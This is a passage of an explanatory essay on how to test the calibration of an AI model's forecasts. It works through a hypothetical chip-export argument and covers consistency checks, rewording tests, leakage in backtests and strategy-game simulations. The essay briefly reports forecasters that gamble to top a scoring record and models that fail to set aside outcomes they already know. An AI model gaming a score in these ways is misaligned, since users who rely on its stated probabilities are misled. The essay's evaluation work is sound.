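A judge probably benefits more from a disagreement it can investigate, as AIA Forecaster's supervisor did by running searches. Equal word limits would also be sensible, because much of the AI's persuasive advantage came from writing more.

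In the chip argument, an opponent could be most useful against premise 5, which says that no other route will work. It would need to name only one plausible route, which the minister could then ask an engineer about. Against premise 1, which says that export controls will hold, the opponent could offer little more than a rival forecast of what governments will do by 2030, and the minister would again have to choose between two fluent forecasts based on which sounded better.

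## How can the calibration of a multi-step argument be tested?

Nobody can score the chip argument before the end of 2030, and even then one result would be weak evidence about calibration, which has to be measured across many claims. To test the 90% figure today, a user has to look at the model's other answers: its forecasts on questions that resolve sooner, its answers to related or reworded questions, and its forecasts of cases that are already over.

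### Keeping score on the parts

The most direct method is to turn each premise into questions that will have definite answers by a set date, and to record the model's probabilities before the answers are known. For example, "Export controls will hold" is too vague to score, but it can be turned into "Will all the governments that now ban the sale of these machines to A still ban it on January 1st 2028?" One argument yields only a handful of such questions, which is too few to test calibration, so most of them have to come from the model's arguments on other subjects.

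Suppose the model has given 90% to 30 claims. About 27 should come true. If the claims are independent and 90% is the right figure, the chance that 22 or fewer come true is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{22}\binom{30}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{30-k}\approx 0.008$$

A result that low would happen by luck about 8 times in 1,000, so it would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

Claims about one crisis are not independent, though. If the 30 claims form ten groups of three, and the claims in each group always come true or fail together, 22 or fewer will come true about 7% of the time even with a perfectly calibrated model. That is nine times as often as if the claims were independent. The claims should therefore come from many unrelated disputes.

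Moderate overconfidence is also hard to detect from a short record. A model that gives its claims 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time would have about a 75% chance of getting more than 22 of the 30 claims right, and so passing the test. With 100 independent claims, the user could set the limit at 82. A calibrated model would have only a 1% chance of getting 82 or fewer right, compared with 73% for the overconfident one.

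The less useful of two forecasters can be better calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her forecasts are more useful but worse calibrated, because 20% of her 10% forecasts came true. Her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

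Paleka and colleagues also warn about forecasters who gamble. Suppose the answers to 20 questions all depend on an election with even odds. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A forecaster who treats the election as decided scores either 0 or 1, so they do worse on average but beat the honest forecaster half the time. The model with the best record could therefore be one that gambled and got lucky. Testing models over several periods, each with different big events, makes this less likely.

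Yes-or-no questions can also hide poor estimates of how high a value might go. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked roughly 30 models to forecast ranges, for example by giving a value that the outcome had a 90% chance of staying below. On series that grow faster and faster and may then break, such as epidemics and hyperinflation, the more capable models gave worse long-range forecasts because their upper limits followed the growth too far. But when the researchers scored forecasts from a strategy game as yes-or-no predictions, the more capable models scored better.

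When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform could stabilize them but followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. So the user should also ask for low, middle and high estimates of how many chips A will make in 2030. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, about one outcome in ten falls below the low (10%) estimate and one in ten above the high (90%) estimate.

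Even if a model's probabilities for single premises are perfectly calibrated, multiplying them can give the wrong probability that all the premises hold, because premises can fail together. The user should therefore also score the model's probabilities for joint claims, such as "premises 1 and 3 will both still hold in 2028".

### Do the numbers contradict each other?

Some faults show up without any outcomes. Suppose the user asks the model three questions in separate conversations and gets these answers:

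- The export controls will hold (premise 1): 90%.
- If they hold, A's own machines will not be ready (premise 3): 80%.
- Both premises will hold: 85%.

By the chain rule, the last figure should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Someone who could bet with the model at its own odds would make money whatever happened. He sells it a ticket, for 85 cents, that pays $1 if both premises hold. He buys one for 80 cents that pays $1 if the machines aren't ready, with his money back if the controls lapse. And he sells it one for 8 cents that pays 80 cents if the controls lapse, which is a fair price if a lapse has a 10% chance. These are his gains and losses in cents:

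| Bet | Both hold | Controls hold, machines ready | Controls lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells "both" | −15 | +85 | +85 |
| Buys "machines not ready" | +20 | −80 | 0 |
| Sells "controls lapse" | +8 | +8 | −72 |
| Total | +13 | +13 | +13 |

The sure profit of 13 cents equals the difference between 85% and 72%. It proves that at least one of the three answers is wrong, but not which one.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed profit in this way to measure how badly a model's forecasts contradict each other. They checked ten rules, and counted a set of answers as a failure if the contradiction was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the chain-rule check on 41% of the sets built from forecasting sites and 66% of those built from news articles.

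Among the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, those that broke the chain rule less also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news. Other rules were much less informative. For example, how closely the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100% had a correlation with accuracy of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Part of the link exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The sample of models was also small and is now old. Still, the method works for distant questions. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions that settle by 2028, and anyone can run them on a model today.

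Newer models contradict themselves less, at least on tidy problems. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a broken machine. He asked for the probability of an event directly, and in separate calls for the parts from which one can calculate it:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

Here z stands for the possible hidden causes. The earlier calculation of the chip conclusion has the same form, with "all premises true" and "some premise false" in place of the causes. The direct answer and the calculated one differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the gap was equivalent to about 9 points near 50%. Models that wrote more didn't generally contradict themselves less. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer,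 while some less consistent ones used thousands.

A model that passes one check may still fail others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five recent models rated a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts in at most 10% of cases. But when a larger dose of a cause should have made the effect more likely, they got the order wrong in 28% to 33% of cases. A user could test for this by asking how likely A is to succeed with 20 advanced machines and, in a new conversation, with 40.

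A contradiction between a model's direct and calculated answers is a useful warning. In Potash's tests, every model made larger errors on questions where the two disagreed more. The direct answer was usually further from the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the calculated answer was for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

But removing the contradictions doesn't remove most of the error. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several ways of reconciling forecasts made by GPT-5.1 with web search:

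| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions between exclusive outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the numbers until they agree | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| An untrained model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| A trained model reads the reasoning and reconciles them | −9.3% | −86% |

A negative change is an improvement. Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more than removing all the contradictions by arithmetic, even though it left more than half of them in place. The trained model did best, but its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% without the written reasoning. So the reasoning contained information that the probabilities lacked, even though the same model that wrote it had contradicted itself.

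Consistent answers can also be uninformative or wrong. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a system that sorts items into three categories. If it gives every category a probability of 1/3 and every "not in this category" 2/3, it passes all the checks, but its answers give no information about any item. In the chip example, answers of 90%, 80% and 72% would be consistent even if the governments dropped the controls next week.

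### Asking the same thing another way

A user can also change something that shouldn't matter, or something that should, and see whether the answer responds as it ought to:

| Change | What a reliable answer should do |
|---|---|
| Ask 20 times in new conversations | Stay within a narrow range |
| Reword the question | Stay about the same |
| Ask for the chance that A succeeds | Add up to 100% with the chance that A fails |
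| Swap A's name for another country's, with the same facts | Stay the same, unless the name brings in other relevant facts |
| Leave premise 3 out of the argument | Fall a little, since the premise may still be true |
| State that premise 3 is false | Fall to the chance that A fails for some other reason, assumed earlier to be 40% |

Each of these comparisons needs several answers to each version of the question. If the model's figures have a standard deviation of 10 points across attempts, the average of 20 attempts is uncertain by about 10/√20 = 2.2 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 3.2. A gap of less than 6 points between two versions of the question could easily be noise.

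Some contradictions are noise, which averaging reduces. Potash asked some of his questions in three wordings to see which contradictions persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted themselves by the same amount overall, but GLM's contradictions mostly changed with the wording, while Gemini's largely remained. Asking Gemini the same question twenty times and averaging the answers would therefore give a more stable number but would not make its views more coherent.

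Swapping names takes care because the order of the names can also affect the answer. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) uses 79 invented disputes with blanks for the two countries. Each type of dispute comes in two versions, so that the country named first is sometimes the aggressor and sometimes the defender. The model is asked which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. If it really prefers one country, it should name a different country for each question. If it names the same country both times, it was probably reacting to the wording or the order, and the researchers leave that case out.

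A name can have a large effect on a model's answer. In one test in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o-mini took China's side against Britain's every time. When the researchers substituted the names, it chose that side only 53% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but the test costs almost nothing to repeat on a new one.

For the chip question, the user should put the relevant facts about country A's money, engineers and machines in the prompt before swapping the name. The model may still know other facts about the real country, so a difference between its answers doesn't prove prejudice, but the user should ask for the reason.

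None of these tests can detect a mistake the model makes every time, such as one it learned from its training text. The same limit applies to other measures that don't require outcomes, such as the Martingale Score for belief entrenchment and the scores for patterns of good reasoning.

### Testing on cases that are already over

A user could test calibration without waiting for new outcomes by *backtesting*, which means having the model forecast past events. For example, the user could collect past attempts by countries to catch up in a restricted technology, give the model only what people knew at the time, and score its forecasts against what happened. The difficulty is leakage, since the model's training data may include how each attempt ended.

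Telling the model to ignore an outcome isn't enough. Li and colleagues' study of the Iran war cites research showing that models told to "pretend not to know" an outcome don't reliably behave that way. Searching only for old pages can also let in later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got results about American electoral politics, which the date became associated with only in January 2021. Some pages had changed since their stated date, and the search engine ranked old pages using later information.

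The choice of questions can also give the answer away. If a 2025 test includes only settled questions and asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and 10% in another had a similar flaw. If a test of settled questions compiled in 2028 asks whether some country "will make leading-edge chips by 2035", the answer must be yes, because only a yes could have settled the question so early.

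Researchers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training text ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison can't identify leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that were settled after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, the pattern people usually take for leakage, because the models' knowledge was more out of date for later events.

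A vague memory is enough to spoil a test. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way toward the true outcome. The remaining distance is 1 − w of what it was, and the Brier score squares it, so the score falls by a fraction

$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

If a model with no memory of the outcome gives 60% to an event that happened, its Brier score is 0.16, where lower is better. If a faint memory of the outcome moves that forecast halfway to 100%, it becomes 80% and the score falls to 0.04, which is three quarters of the improvement that a forecast of 100% would give.

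Zhang and Stadie offer two better checks. One looks for a jump in error at the cutoff, since ordinary knowledge becomes outdated gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. The other compares the model with a second model that can't know the outcomes but whose knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate. Using these methods, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the usual comparison would have flagged. Backtests can therefore be informative if the tester has such a comparison.

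The steps of an argument can also be checked for information from after the forecast date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a forecast's rationale into single claims and works out when each became known. For example, if a model is asked to forecast from 2015 and supports premise 3 with a factory fire from 2017, that premise contains leaked information. This check can't detect a leak when the model has memorized the outcome but supports it with reasons that were available in 2015.

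The cleanest way to test a model's forecasts on past events is to use a model that never read about the outcome. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of twelve models with training cutoffs one year apart, from 2013 to 2024, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one with a much earlier cutoff. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls removing all modern knowledge from an AI the dream setup for testing long-term forecasts. A researcher could score a 30-year forecast from a 1913 model immediately, because the outcome is already known.

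However, it is hard to keep later information out of old text. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions another model that had information about the president in 1936 despite a 1930 cutoff. The DatedGPT models are also tiny, with 1.3 billion parameters each. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents its dated models as a conservative lower bound on how accurate forecasts can be. A lower bound is useful for studying how predictable the world is, but the calibration of a small model with an early cutoff is very weak evidence about the calibration of the large model that wrote the chip argument.

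### Replaying a world with one thing changed

History also happened only once, so it can't show what lifting the export controls would have done. A game can. Freeciv is a free strategy game in the style of Civilization, in which several countries build cities, develop technology, trade and fight. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use it as follows:

1. Let computer-controlled players play to turn 60 and save the game.
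2. Give a model a written report on the state of the world and ask for forecasts.
3. Continue the game and score them.
4. For a causal question, copy the saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and continue from there.

For ordinary conditional forecasts, researchers could instead compare many games in which an event happened by itself with many in which it didn't. The two answers can differ, as with the export controls, where a conditional forecast doubled the apparent effect of lifting them. Researchers could also replay the same starting point many times with different random numbers. They could then check a claim given a 90% probability against the share of replays in which it came true, which is impossible for a claim about the real 2030.

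The models' forecasts were less accurate for events further ahead. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues also cite an analysis in which about half of the treasury outcomes at the longest horizons fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts, when only a tenth should have.

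In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 475 Freeciv worlds and found them poor at judging causes. Most predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but not its size. In the main setting, all eleven did worse than a forecaster who assumed the changes had no effect. Among predictions with the right direction, 17% to 35%, depending on the model, were more than twice the real effect.

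The models also moved their forecasts about as much after a *placebo*, a change with little or no relevance, as after a relevant change. In an earlier trial by Lee and colleagues, a placebo condition hardly altered Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, but that result is for one model, and an average score can stay the same while individual forecasts move in both directions. A user who tells a model that A's machine has passed its tests can therefore expect an exaggerated response, which is another reason to compare that response with the model's response to irrelevant good news.

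The game also lets researchers check intermediate steps, because the program records everything. When models had to forecast intermediate states before giving a final answer, between 4.7% and 9.5% of their predictions beat a simple trend forecast on the final answer but not on the steps. On a question about the real world in 2030, nobody could have distinguished these predictions from well-founded successes.

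How much the game results carry over to real politics is uncertain. Models that scored well on *CivWorldBench* also tended to score well on three real-world forecasting leaderboards, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.95, but each comparison covered only four to six models. Opponents in Freeciv also follow fixed rules, and its leaders don't face elections. The benchmark can show that a model misjudges causes in general, but not how many points the model's estimate for the chip controls is off by.

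### An audit of the chip argument

Suppose the user now applies these methods to the model's 90%. The test results below are invented, like the example itself.

She first defines "in volume" as 20,000 wafers a month for three months in a row. (A wafer is the silicon disk on which a factory prints many chips.) She then looks up the model's record. It had given 90% to 30 earlier claims, all from separate disputes, and 24 of them came true. A calibrated model would get 24 or fewer right about 7% of the time, so the record suggests overconfidence without proving it. She therefore reads each of the model's 90% figures, including the one for the conclusion, as 85%, halfway between the stated 90% and the observed 80%.

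Next she checks the numbers against each other. The model's estimate for each premise was 90%, assuming the earlier ones hold, and it now puts the chance that A fails at 40% if any premise is false. If each premise is given 85% instead, the probability that they all hold is 0.44, and the probability that A fails is 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.4 = 0.67. She prefers this to the direct estimate of 85% because she can check and update its parts. In Potash's tests, neither method was more accurate for every model.

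She then asks about each premise 20 times. Four of them stay near 90%, but premise 3, on A's own machines, averages 75%, so the original 90% was an unusually high sample. She subtracts the same five points and uses 70%. Asking the opposite question and using a neutral country name make no difference beyond noise. When she states that A's machine has passed its tests, the model's figure for the conclusion drops to 45%, close to the 40% it should be, while irrelevant good news hardly changes it. The estimate for the conclusion is now 62%.

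Finally, she looks for past cases in which a country overcame at least one of the main obstacles to a restricted technology. She finds ten, and six of those countries still missed their target date. That suggests the chance of failing when a premise is false is 60% rather than 40%. Ten cases are few, and historians chose which ones to write about, so she moves only halfway, to 50%. This raises the probability of the conclusion to 68%.

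| Stage | Reason for the change | Chance that A fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | | 90% |
| Record | Only 24 of 30 similar claims came true | 85% |
| Consistency | The premises don't support the direct figure | 67% |
| Repeated questions | Premise 3 was less certain than one answer suggested | 62% |
| Past cases | Countries often fail even when one obstacle gives way | 68% |

The 68% is less precise than it looks. If she trusted the record fully, putting four premises at 80% and premise 3 at 65%, and kept the model's 40%, she would get 56%. If she ignored the record, putting four premises at 90% and premise 3 at 75%, and accepted the 60% from past cases, she would get 80%. She could report the conclusion like this:

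> **Conclusion:** Country A will probably not make leading-edge chips in volume (20,000 wafers a month for three months) by the end of 2030. The probability that it won't is about 70%, and anything from 55% to 80% is defensible. If A's own lithography machine passes its production tests, that probability falls to about 50%.
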